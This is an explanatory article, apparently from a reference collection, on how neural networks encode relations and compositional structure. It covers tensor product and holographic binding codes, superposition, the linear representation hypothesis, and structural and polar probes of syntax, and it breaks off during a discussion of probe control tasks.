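# How neural networks represent relations and compositional structure

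## What is relational structure, and why is it hard to put into a vector?

A neural network is a mathematical function, fitted to data, that turns its input into lists of numbers, called vectors, and computes an output from them. The vector it computes for an input, or for part of one, at a given stage of processing is its representation of that input or part. Researchers know a fair amount about how these vectors record which things an input mentions. Understanding how they record the arrangement of those things is harder, and work on this problem runs from Frank Rosenblatt's writing on early networks in 1961 to experiments on the large language models of 2026.

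The sentences "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" contain the same words but describe different events. The simplest way to build a vector for a sentence is to add up the vectors of its words. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which "dogs" has the vector [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" has [0.6, 1.8], so "dogs jump" gets [2.6, 1.5]. But addition ignores order, so "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" get the same total, and no later computation on that total alone can recover who did the chasing. A representation has to record how the parts are arranged to distinguish these sentences, or to distinguish 4 − 7 from 7 − 4, or "if P, then Q" from "if Q, then P".

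### Categories, relations and generating rules

A network that sorts photographs has to represent the category of each image, such as "dog". It could represent "dog" with a single number that is high for dogs and low for everything else.

A relation is a link between two or more things in which each has its own part, as in "x chases y" or "x is the parent of y". A list of what the input contains (dogs, cats, chasing) doesn't show which animals are chasing which. This missing information is usually described in terms of roles and fillers. A role is a position in a structure, such as the subject of a sentence or the third item of a list, and a filler is whatever occupies it, such as "dogs" or the letter Z. Binding means recording which filler goes with which role, or which thing goes with which attribute.

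Structure can also lie in the rule that generated the data. An addition table comes from an arithmetic operation, the sentences of a language from a grammar, and some sequences from a random process with hidden states. A network trained on such data could memorise individual examples or learn to represent the quantities the rule operates on.

Relations and generating rules both produce many combinations from few parts. In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues used sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", with 80 nouns available as subject or object and 16 verbs. Those 96 words allow 80 × 16 × 80 = 102,400 sentences, including those in which the same noun appears twice. A system that gave each sentence its own label would need 102,400 labels, but one that can represent words, roles and which word fills which role would need far fewer, and it might handle sentences absent from its training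 data.

### The parts of a network

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a neural network as a cascade of affine and non-linear maps applied to vectors. An affine map multiplies a vector by a table of fitted numbers (the weights) and adds a constant. A non-linear map does something no affine map can, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, as the common ReLU does. One round of these two steps is called a layer.

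Language models first cut text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which keep a separate vector for each token at each layer. "Dogs jump." would typically have three vectors per layer, the last for the full stop. In the seven models that McCoy and colleagues examined, each vector holds between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers. The running vector at each token is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its own result to it. Attention heads move information between tokens. For a given token, a head computes how much to take from the vectors of other tokens and adds a transformed mixture of them to that token's stream. In models that generate text, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

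Giving every token its own vector solves only part of the problem. "Dogs" and "cats" then have separate vectors, and each can carry a mark of position. But the model predicts the next token from the residual stream at a single token, so whatever the prediction needs from the rest of the sentence has to end up there. That one vector then holds facts about several words, and it again has to represent how they are arranged. McCoy and colleagues concentrated on the full stop because it is the earliest point at which a vector can draw on the entire sentence.

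### Features and the linear representation hypothesis

A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". The literature has not agreed on a more exact definition. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) reports three in use: any function of the input, a property that a person can interpret, and whatever an infinitely large network might represent with a single neuron, meaning one number in a layer's vector. Networks mostly use what *Representational Capacity* (2026) describes as distributed representations, in which each feature is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many features. This makes a direction in the space of possible vectors the natural place to look for a feature.

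The linear representation hypothesis builds on this by holding that a representation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write it as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where h is the network's vector and each c stands for one concept. Other versions weight each term by how strongly the concept is present. To read a concept back, one takes the inner product of h with that concept's direction, which measures how far h extends along it.

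A great deal of research relies on the linear representation hypothesis, but papers don't always mean the same thing by it. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The strong version, that every feature is a direction, has known counterexamples. Some language models place the days of the week on a circle, and one kind of recurrent network, which reads its input item by item, stores position in concentric shells. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that it doesn't cover a failed case.

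Lee and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state the model, layer, feature and data for every claim. Their best example is a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes (small models trained to read a chosen property out of a representation) told black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my piece or yours" reached 99%. The first probes missed this linear structure because they were trained to detect colour instead of ownership. Lee and colleagues also point out that proofs that training favours linear structure apply to a model's last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Nobody has yet explained this difference. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as "a family" rather than a single claim.

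### Superposition

Models seem to encode far more features than their vectors have dimensions, which is called superposition. A space with n dimensions holds at most n directions at right angles to each other, so some features have to overlap. This overlap causes interference, which means that a reading along one feature's direction also picks up some of the others.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five features in two dimensions, whose directions form a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring features are active together, each reads 1.31 instead of 1. The error is larger when the two active features are not neighbours: each reads 0.19, and the inactive feature between them reads 0.62. When all five are active, the vectors cancel and every feature reads 0. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active on any one input. Higher dimensions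 help greatly because they allow a very large number of almost perpendicular directions. *Representational Capacity* states that the number of representable concepts can grow exponentially with the dimension.

How many features fit also depends on how the network reads them. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), two sparse features can share a single dimension with almost no loss if the readout includes a ReLU, whereas any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The paper also distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, in which single neurons respond to several unrelated features. Rotating perpendicular feature directions away from the neuron axes produces polysemantic neurons without superposition.

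Adding the vectors for "dogs", "chase" and "cats" loses the information about who chases whom, even if their directions are exactly perpendicular and the space has room to spare. A reader can recover all three words from the sum without error, but can't tell which animal is chasing the other. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck, which get the same sum. A wider network fixes interference between directions, but it doesn't solve this problem.

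### The binding problem

Neuroscience has an older name for this difficulty, the binding problem, which is the problem of how a brain joins the colour, shape and motion of one object when different cells respond to each. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) extends the term to artificial networks and defines it as the "inability to dynamically and flexibly combine (bind) information that is distributed throughout the network". Its standard example is a scene with a red apple and a green pear. A representation with one feature each for red, green, apple and pear would switch on all four for this scene, and the same four for a green apple and a red pear, so it cannot distinguish the two. The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg called this the superposition catastrophe in 1986. "Superposition" here means laying one pattern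 on top of another, and does not imply a shortage of dimensions.

Greff and colleagues divide the problem into segregation (forming separate entities from raw input), representation (keeping the information about each entity separate) and composition (using the entities to make new inferences). They attribute the problem to how information flows through a network. The weights largely determine this flow and are fixed after training, so the network has trouble regrouping information to suit each input.

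The diagnosis dates from 2020 and no longer describes well what networks can do. Language models now perform well on arithmetic, logic and computer code, which depend on how elements are arranged. McCoy and colleagues start from that success and ask how networks bind. A separate dispute, over whether networks bind as reliably as symbolic systems do, goes back to Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 attack on neural networks as models of thought. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) considers it open.

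### A separate feature for every pairing

An obvious fix that keeps the plain sum is for the network to have one feature for "cats as subject", another for "cats as object", and so on, each with its own unrelated direction. The two sentences about chasing then have different sums, and the linear representation hypothesis doesn't need to change.

A small task needs few such features: the grammar with 80 nouns and 16 verbs needs only 80 + 80 + 16 = 176. But the count grows with the number of words multiplied by the number of positions, and a natural language has many of both. For illustration, 50,000 words and 100 grammatical positions would require five million features, and the number of positions has no fixed limit because clauses can sit inside clauses. Zhang and McCoy call the number "hopelessly large", and for the same reason McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to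 work this way.

A few million pairings might well fit, so this is weaker than it looks as an argument about storage alone. *Representational Capacity* notes that researchers have extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives mathematically that, under reasonable sparsity, the number of features one layer can hold and keep accessible to the next layer is exponential in its number of neurons.

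A more serious problem with atomic pairings is that they share nothing. If "cats as subject" and "cats as object" have unrelated directions, the vectors do not show that both concern cats, and what a network learns about one doesn't help it with the other. It would have to be trained on every word in every position. Greff and colleagues raise a similar objection to features specific to each object. Such features avoid the superposition catastrophe, but they lack a common format, so the network can't easily compare one object with another.

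It can be hard to tell from outside which scheme a network uses. Wattenberg and Viégas consider a network that binds by multiplying vectors together, as in Smolensky's tensor product representation of 1990. With m basic features, such a network produces up to m² distinct directions, one per pair. A researcher who catalogues these directions one at a time could mistake "cats as subject" for a basic feature, although the network built it out of "cats" and "subject". The researcher could tell the two cases apart by fitting a single linear map (multiplication by one fixed table of numbers) that turns some nouns' "as subject" vectors into their "as object" vectors, then testing whether the same map works for the remaining nouns. The difference between a noun's two vectors can still vary from noun to noun.

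### Compositionality and how to measure it

A code that builds "cats as subject" from reusable parts is compositional. In the study of language, compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a whole is determined by the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Idioms are the usual exception. The principle can be written as M(f(a, b)) = F(M(a), M(b)), where f is a grammatical rule that joins a and b, M gives the meaning of an expression, and F computes the meaning of the combination from the meanings of a and b. The same definition applies to networks if M(a) is the vector for a.

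There is no agreed measure of how compositional something is. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* that the familiar descriptions don't provide a number, and that earlier measures in machine learning require someone to specify the parts, or the permitted way of combining them, in advance. They propose a measure based on compression. A computer program, for example, can be written as a library of reusable functions plus the code that calls them, with the library chosen to make the total as short as possible. Suppose we split the program in two and find the best library for each half. If a block of code occurs once in each half, turning it into a function shortens the whole program but neither half on its own. The whole program's library then contains a function that neither half's library has, and the score is the size of that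 addition.

Formally, the score is K(m | m₁, m₂), the length of the shortest program that produces m when given m₁ and m₂. Here m is the best model of the whole object (the counterpart of the library), and m₁ and m₂ are the best models of its two parts. Two unrelated programs side by side score about zero, however complex each one is, because their joint library is only the two libraries put together. Repetition alone doesn't raise the score either, since a second half that only reuses the first half's library also scores about zero.

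Elmoznino and colleagues tested the idea by searching for objects with high scores. In one experiment they evolved strings of 128 symbols, from an alphabet of eight, over 2,000 generations. They modelled each string with a small grammar, a set of replacement rules such as A → 01 and B → AA, which lets B stand for 0101. Strings selected for compositionality had more deeply nested grammars than strings selected for total structure, even though their grammars had fewer and shorter rules. That result is partly built in, because they used similar grammar-fitting methods to compute the score and to judge the outcome. In a second experiment they evolved images, using small neural networks instead of grammars as the models. Selection for compositionality produced unified pictures with recurring motifs, while selection for total structure produced bands of unrelated colour. This comparison rests on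 three runs, and they judged the pictures partly by eye.

The exact score is uncomputable because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case, and it is unknown how much the approximations depend on the choice of compressor. The score also depends on how the object is divided. Splitting a text into clauses can give a different profile from splitting it into equal halves, and the definition does not determine which division is right. Elmoznino and colleagues conjecture that an object's natural division is the one with the largest total score, but they leave the question open.

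## How could a vector hold a relation in principle?

A plain sum of word vectors loses the roles because every word enters it in the same way. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying each word's vector by a vector for its role before adding. He introduced this method, called the tensor product representation, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1987). *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) contains the full theory, and in it Smolensky explained that the work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Most of the smaller codes that followed are compressed versions of the same idea. Transformers can instead leave the words in separate vectors and have one refer to another.

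### The tensor product representation

The method starts by splitting a structure into fillers and roles. Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. Their outer product, f rᵀ, is a matrix with a row for each number in f and a column for each number in r, and each entry is the product of the two numbers that meet there. Adding up the matrices for all the pairs gives the representation of the whole structure:

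T = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + … + fₙrₙᵀ

Suppose that "dogs" is (1, 2) and "cats" is (3, 1). The agent role, for the chaser, is (1, 1), and the patient role, for the one chased, is (1, −1). If we leave out the verb for now, dogs as agent in "dogs chase cats" gives a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), and cats as patient gives one with rows (3, −3) and (1, −1). Their sum has rows (4, −2) and (3, 1). The swapped sentence, "cats chase dogs", gives rows (4, 2) and (3, −1). The plain sum of the two animal vectors is (4, 3) for both sentences.

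The first column of both matrices is (4, 3), the plain sum. The extra information is in the second column, which is dogs minus cats, (−2, 1), for the first sentence and cats minus dogs, (2, −1), for the other.

Recovering a filler from T is called unbinding. To find the agent, we multiply T by the unbinding vector (1/2, 1/2). For "dogs chase cats", the top row gives 4 × 1/2 − 2 × 1/2 = 1 and the bottom row gives 3 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), or dogs. For "cats chase dogs", the same vector gives (3, 1), or cats. To find the patient, we use the vector (1/2, −1/2) instead.

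This works because (1/2, 1/2) has an inner product of 1 with the agent role and 0 with the patient role. In general, multiplying T by an unbinding vector uⱼ gives the sum of every filler fᵢ weighted by rᵢ · uⱼ. If that weight is 1 for role j and 0 for every other role, the result is fⱼ. A full set of unbinding vectors exists exactly when the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Zhang and McCoy find the unbinding vectors by inverting the matrix whose columns are the role vectors. When the roles are perpendicular, as they are here, each unbinding vector is the role vector divided by its squared length. Smolensky also requires each role to have only one filler, since unbinding a role with two fillers returns their sum.

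The unbinding vector for the agent doesn't depend on which animal is the agent, so it works even for a word that has never filled that role. This is the main advantage over a separate feature for every pairing. The inner product of two pairs equals the inner product of their fillers times the inner product of their roles, so perpendicular roles make "dogs as agent" and "dogs as patient" perpendicular too. The advantage therefore doesn't come from any resemblance between them. They are still related by a rule that is the same for every animal, since reversing the sign of the second column turns any animal's agent matrix into its patient matrix.

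If the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the matrix for "dogs chase cats" has dogs in its first column and cats in its second. Greff and colleagues note that with such roles a tensor product reduces to a set of separate slots, one for each item. Smolensky used the same observation in 1987 to unify earlier network designs. Some of these had one unit for each letter in each position, and others had a pool of units for each position. Those designs have a hard limit on the number of positions, and a network with separate pools cannot represent two positions as similar. Roles spread over many numbers can overlap, so what a network learns about one role can carry over to a similar one.

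### Size, nesting and crowded roles

The drawback is the size of the matrix, which is the product of the filler and role dimensions. If fillers have 1,000 numbers and roles have 100, the matrix has 100,000 entries, far more than the few thousand numbers in a typical residual stream.

Nesting multiplies the number of dimensions again. In "foxes know that dogs chase cats", the dogs are the agent within the thing known. We can treat the whole matrix for "dogs chase cats" as a filler and bind it to a role for the thing known, but the result is a three-way array of 1,000 × 100 × 100 = 10 million numbers. Each additional level of nesting multiplies that number by 100. However, this representation makes operations on structures simple. For binary trees, Smolensky shows that extracting the left branch, extracting the right branch and joining two trees are linear maps.

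Smolensky also found a three-way product in an existing network, David Rumelhart and James McClelland's model of the English past tense. That model represents the vowel of "week" together with its neighbours as [i] ⊗ ([w] ⊗ [k]), where ⊗ stands for the tensor product. Each unit detects one feature of the vowel combined with one feature of each neighbouring sound. Rumelhart and McClelland kept only some of these units, an early way of limiting how many the product needs.

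Using fewer dimensions for the roles has its own drawback, because a space of d dimensions holds at most d linearly independent vectors. Suppose we add the verb to our two-dimensional example, with the role vector (1, 0) and the filler "chase" = (2, 2). The new role is half the sum of the other two, so the three are no longer independent. The matrix for "dogs chase cats" becomes (6, −2) and (5, 1), and unbinding the agent gives (2, 3). This is "dogs" plus half of "chase", and it is closer to "chase" than to "dogs". We can't choose a better unbinding vector, because the conditions for agent and patient already determine it completely. In the extreme case, agent and patient have the same vector, and we can recover only the sum of the two animals' vectors.

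The damage is usually much smaller in higher dimensions, where role vectors can be nearly perpendicular. If we choose the roles at random and unbind with the role vector itself, the interference has about (L − 1)/d times the power of the signal, where L is the number of pairs and d is the dimension of the role vectors. With ten pairs and 100-dimensional roles, the interference has about 9% of the signal's power. As more roles are added, the representation blurs gradually instead of reaching a fixed limit, which Smolensky calls graceful saturation. McCoy and colleagues report that unbinding can remain highly accurate in practice even when the roles are not independent.

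### Linear transformations and holographic codes

A network's representation is a vector of fixed length, so a matrix has to be turned into a vector of that length before the two can be compared. McCoy and colleagues do this with a linearly transformed tensor product, h = W vec(T) + b, where vec(T) is the matrix T unrolled into one long vector, W is a fixed table of weights and b is a constant vector. W is needed partly because the unrolled matrix may have the wrong length. For example, it can't have 127 entries unless the fillers or the roles have only one dimension, because 127 is prime. A network may also store the same structure in a shuffled, rotated or stretched form, and W can correct for these differences.

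W can also compress T by producing fewer numbers than T contains. It then has to discard something, so T can be fully recovered only if the matrices that actually occur fill a small part of the space of possible matrices. Many of the more compact codes amount to a particular choice of W.

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from the early 1990s, bind two vectors of length N into a third vector of length N. The operation is circular convolution:

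cₖ = Σᵢ aᵢ bₖ₋ᵢ

The index wraps around, so the position before the first is the last. Each number in c is therefore the sum of the entries along one diagonal of the outer product, where a diagonal that leaves the matrix on one side continues on the other. In two dimensions, the first number adds the top-left and bottom-right entries, and the second adds the other two. The matrix for "dogs chase cats" shrinks to (4 + 1, −2 + 3) = (5, 1), and the one for the swapped sentence shrinks to (3, 5). The two codes still differ, although each has half as many numbers as its matrix.

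With these roles, the code keeps only the sum of the agent's two numbers and the difference between the patient's two numbers. We can work out from (5, 1) that the agent's numbers add up to 3 and the patient's differ by 2. The numbers in the vector for dogs add up to 3 and those in the vector for cats add up to 4, so if we know the agent is one of these two, it must be dogs. But an unfamiliar agent with the vector (0, 3) would produce the same code. We can often identify a filler from a compressed code if we have a list of candidates, even though we can't reconstruct an arbitrary filler from it.

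Practical versions use long random vectors. To unbind a filler, one combines the code with the role vector in a reversed form of convolution, which gives the filler plus noise. *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures* (Hiratani and Sompolinsky, 2022) reports the error on a scale where always answering with a vector of zeros scores 1. For large N, holographic codes score 1/2 with a single bound pair, which means the noise is as strong as the signal. For random vectors, each additional pair adds about the same amount of noise again.

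The result of unbinding is still usable if the vectors are long. With ten pairs and vectors of 1,000 numbers, it has a correlation of about 0.3 with the correct filler, while the best accidental match among 50,000 unrelated random vectors would reach only about 0.13. A final step, usually called clean-up, picks the closest known vector, which will therefore nearly always be the right one. Errors are more likely with real words than with random vectors, because words with related meanings, such as "dogs" and "wolves", tend to have similar vectors.

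Hiratani and Sompolinsky also looked for better codes of the same size by numerically optimising the binding rule for vectors of 48 numbers. From ten random starting points, the error for one pair converged to 1/5. The resulting rule cuts the vectors into blocks of eight and multiplies them as octonions, an eight-dimensional extension of the complex numbers. This advantage disappears when a code has to hold many pairs, where a random binding rule does as well as octonions or holographic codes. Testing a code on a single pair can also be misleading. For example, c = a + b is a perfect code for one pair, since subtracting b returns a, but it fails for several pairs because addition doesn't record which vectors belong together.

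### Binding with a matrix for each role

Another way to keep the size fixed is to give each role its own matrix. The vector r = Ax + By then represents the ordered pair (x, y), where A and B are fixed matrices. Suppose the vector for "dogs" is (1, 2), the vector for "cats" is (3, 1), A leaves a vector unchanged, and B swaps its two numbers. "Dogs chase cats" becomes (1, 2) + (1, 3) = (2, 5), and "cats chase dogs" becomes (3, 1) + (2, 1) = (5, 2).

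Wattenberg and Viégas explain how to read such a code when A and B are random rotations and the basic features have nearly perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on. The rotated directions Av₁, Bv₁, Av₂, Bv₂ and so on are then nearly perpendicular too. The code's inner product with Av₁ shows whether x has the first feature, and its inner product with Bv₁ shows the same for y. Each role adds a full set of directions to the same space, so interference increases with the number of roles. If A has low rank, it flattens the space into fewer dimensions, and only the features that survive the flattening are readable.

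The same method can represent trees. A parent node with children c₁ and c₂ gets the vector M₁c₁ + M₂c₂, which is the same size as its children's vectors and so can be the child of another node. The order of matrix multiplication generally matters, so the left child of a right child gets a different code from the right child of a left child. Circular convolution also allows nesting at a fixed size, but the order of its factors doesn't matter, so it needs an extra step, such as shuffling one of the vectors, to distinguish those two positions.

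Transformers have something close to this built in, because an attention head adds a transformed mixture of other tokens' vectors to the residual stream. Wattenberg and Viégas caution that the match is inexact, because transformers also apply non-linear steps, their attention heads use low-rank matrices, and training doesn't guarantee that the matrices of different heads are nearly perpendicular to each other.

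Matrix binding could also complicate the search for features. In a hypothetical example from Wattenberg and Viégas, one layer takes the previous token's vector, multiplies it by a matrix A, and adds the result to the current token's vector. If v is the direction for toxic content, toxicity then has two directions, v for the current token and Av for the previous one. A probe might predict toxic output well from Av alone, while preventing that output would mainly require changing v. They suggest this as one possible reason why the best direction for predicting a model's behaviour often differs from the best direction for changing it.

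### Why these codes belong to one family

Vector symbolic architectures bind vectors in pairs, add the bound pairs together and unbind them, usually without increasing the number of dimensions. Holographic reduced representations are one example. In Multiply-Add-Permute, introduced by Ross Gayler, binding multiplies two vectors element by element. Pentti Kanerva's binary spatter codes use vectors of zeros and ones and bind them with exclusive or, which gives 1 wherever they differ.

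Hiratani and Sompolinsky's general formula makes the connection to tensor products clear. They write each number of a code as

cₖ = Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼₖ aᵢ bⱼ

The products aᵢbⱼ are the entries of the outer product, so choosing the coefficients P means choosing W. If P keeps every entry separate, the result is the full tensor product. If it adds the entries for which i + j equals k, with wrapping, the result is circular convolution. If it keeps only the main diagonal, the result is elementwise multiplication. Exclusive or is also elementwise multiplication if we write 0 as +1 and 1 as −1.

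McCoy and colleagues state that all major vector symbolic architectures are special cases of linearly transformed tensor products. This is true of binding and adding, but Kanerva's codes also round the sum back to zeros and ones, which no linear map can do.

Matrix binding fits too. With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), the unrolled matrix is the vector x followed by the vector y, and a W made of A and B side by side turns it into Ax + By. Conversely, once W and a role vector are fixed, binding any filler to that role multiplies the filler by a fixed matrix. For circular convolution, each column of that matrix is the role vector, shifted down one place further than in the previous column, so a holographic role takes N numbers to specify, compared with N² for an unrestricted matrix.

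The family also includes the scheme that gives every pairing its own unrelated feature. If each word and each role has a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, T has one entry per pairing, and W can assign any direction to each entry. A good fit between a network and a linearly transformed tensor product therefore doesn't prove that the network reuses the same parts across pairings. McCoy and colleagues recognise this problem and also test whether a fitted tensor product predicts pairings left out of the fitting. A good fit also doesn't identify which member of the family a network uses.

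### Keeping the parts at separate tokens

All the codes so far put the whole relation into one vector. A transformer has a vector for every token, so it can keep "dogs" and "cats" in separate vectors and add a reference from one to the other.

One kind of reference is a pointer, which records a position. Wattenberg and Viégas write it as tᵢ + Aᵣpⱼ, where tᵢ is the vector at token i, pⱼ is a vector for position j and Aᵣ is a matrix for the relation. In "dogs chase cats", the token "cats" could hold its own content plus a reference to the first position, marked as the position of its chaser. A later attention head could use this reference to find the first token and copy information from it. This is matrix binding again, but it binds an address instead of the content. The address takes up the same space whether the position holds a single word or the summary of a long clause.

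The alternative is a shared identifier, like a key that links two tables in a database. The network gives "square" and "red" one arbitrary label, and "circle" and "blue" another. A matrix A_id extracts the labels, and two tokens belong together if A_id t₁ ≈ A_id t₂. The labels have no meaning of their own and only need to be far enough apart to distinguish the pairs. A method that searches for directions with a fixed meaning could therefore miss them. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt reported evidence of such labels in language models in 2023.

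References also have limits. In a model that generates text, a token can refer only to earlier tokens, so "dogs" can't refer to a later "cats". Following a reference takes an additional attention step. A prediction that depends on several items at once may still need one of the single-vector codes at the final token.

### Capacity, noise and reading out

Wattenberg and Viégas group these mechanisms by whether they rely on matrices, tensors or references across tokens. The grouping is useful for recognising the mechanisms in a network, although matrices and tensors overlap mathematically, and references across tokens also use matrices. It omits some proposals, such as the codes Greff and colleagues describe, which mark the features of one object by having their neurons fire at the same moment. These codes, however, require networks quite different from today's.

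The table compares the main options for L pairs. The noise figures approximate the ratio of noise power to signal power for long random vectors.

| Code | Size | Noise | Reading out a filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | Filler size × role size | None with independent roles; (L − 1)/role size with random roles | Multiply by an unbinding vector |
| One rotation matrix per role | Filler size | L − 1 | Reverse the role's rotation, then find the closest known filler |
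| Holographic code | Filler size | L | Combine with the role vector, then find the closest known filler |
| Reference across tokens | One vector per token, including space for an address or label | None from mixing contents; errors if two addresses or labels are too similar | Use attention to fetch the token |

The tensor product is the only single-vector code here that can return several unfamiliar fillers exactly, but it needs a lot of space. The fixed-size codes suit cases with few pairs and a known vocabulary. Hiratani and Sompolinsky focus on small numbers of pairs because people seem to hold fewer than ten in short-term memory. References avoid most of the noise by never mixing the contents, but they require the original tokens to remain available. A transformer keeps those tokens available, but a recurrent network that has to compress its whole input into one vector can't use references.

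## What can probes and other tools show about structure inside a network?

The codes in the previous section are ones a network could use. To find out what a trained network does, researchers either read information out of its vectors or change the vectors and see how the output responds. To read information out, they usually train a probe on the network's vectors for many inputs while keeping the network fixed. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. It closely resembles unbinding, and Zhang and McCoy derive linear probes from tensor products.

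### The structural probe

Linguists often describe the grammar of a sentence with a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "dogs chase cats", both nouns link to the verb. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "dogs" and "cats" are each 1 from "chase" and 2 from each other. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the vectors of language models reproduce these distances.

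A word's vector holds much besides grammar, so they looked for a matrix B that keeps only the relevant part. They fitted B so that

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of links between words i and j

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the two words' vectors at one layer, and ‖…‖² is the squared length. Training reduces the average gap between the two sides over all pairs of words, using sentences whose trees people had already drawn. The same B has to work for every sentence.

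Suppose a model gives "dogs" the vector (1, 0, 5), "chase" (0, 0, 2) and "cats" (0, 1, 4). The squared distances are 10 between "dogs" and "chase", 5 between "chase" and "cats", and 3 between "dogs" and "cats", which wrongly makes the two animals the closest pair. If B drops the third number, the vectors become (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the squared distances become 1, 1 and 2, as in the tree.

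Squared distances can match a parse tree exactly if each link is a step of length 1 in its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two words then equals the number of links between them. Ordinary distances couldn't fit a verb with three dependents, because three points can't all be at distance 1 from the verb and 2 from each other. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances also worked better in practice.

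*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's introduction to the method, gives a harder example, "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" is next to "was" and "chef" is much further away, but in the tree "chef" is only one link from "was" and "store" is four. A model that relied on nearness would wrongly connect "was out of food" to the store.

Hewitt and Manning scored the probe by connecting the words of each test sentence into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance, then counting the percentage of links that were correct. The best layer of BERT-large, a language model from 2018, scored 82.5%, and ELMo, a recurrent model from the same year, scored 77.0%. Linking every word to the next one scored 48.9%. Vectors from a recurrent layer with random weights scored 59.8%, so a good part of the score doesn't depend on anything the models learned about grammar.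 The probe needed only 64 to 128 dimensions, compared with 1,024 in each of BERT-large's vectors. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still uses the method, fitting the same kind of matrix with 64 output dimensions.

### The polar probe

The structural probe doesn't show who is chasing whom in "cats chase dogs". The distances are the same as in "dogs chase cats", with two links between the animals and one from each animal to the verb. Hewitt and Manning also trained a probe for depth, the number of links between a word and the top of the tree. Depth gives each link a direction, but both animals are one link below the verb, so depth doesn't show which one is the subject.

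*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) added a condition on direction. Its polar probe is trained to make B(hᵢ − hⱼ) point the same way for every pair of words with the same grammatical relation, and at right angles for pairs with different relations. In the example above, the step from "chase" to its subject is (1, 0) and the step to its object is (0, 1), so for "cats chase dogs", "cats" would have to be at (1, 0) and "dogs" at (0, 1). The distances are the same as before, but the two nouns have swapped positions. Going from "dogs" to "chase" instead of from "chase" to "dogs" reverses the sign of the step, so the sign shows which word depends on the other.

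Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how well the direction of a step separates links of the same type from links of different types, where guessing scores 50%. The polar probe scored 95%, the structural probe 74%, and the raw vectors 80%, perhaps because the raw vectors already cluster by word class, such as noun or verb. A polar probe trained on a model with random weights scored 50%, so the probe can't produce the relation types on its own. On the full task of finding the right link with the right type and direction, the polar probe scored 70.2% for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama 2 7B and 60.6% for Mistral 7B. BERT may do better because it uses the words on both sides, while the other two models use only earlier words.

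The polar probe worked best with about 128 dimensions, far fewer than a large tensor product would need. But the two aren't direct alternatives, because the polar probe reads a relation from the difference between two tokens' vectors, so no single vector has to hold the whole tree.

Average scores on ordinary text can hide systematic errors. A follow-up, *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025), tested both probes on 80,000 generated sentences. Placing the subject just three words from its verb lowered accuracy on the link between them by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nouns in between, such as "cat" in "the mouse by the cat moves", also lowered accuracy. For very deep links in natural text, the probes did about as well as the raw vectors. The predictability of the words made little difference, and overall the probes still found grammatical links much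 more accurately than the baselines. It isn't clear how many of the errors come from the models and how many from the probes, which were trained on ordinary text.

### Why a successful probe can mislead

A probe is a trained model, so it may learn the task instead of revealing what the network represents. If a vector merely identifies the word "dogs", a powerful enough probe can memorise that "dogs" is a noun and score well, even if the network has no representation of nouns.

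Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task. Their main example is labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they give each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and keep it fixed wherever the word occurs. These labels have no connection to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising the words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

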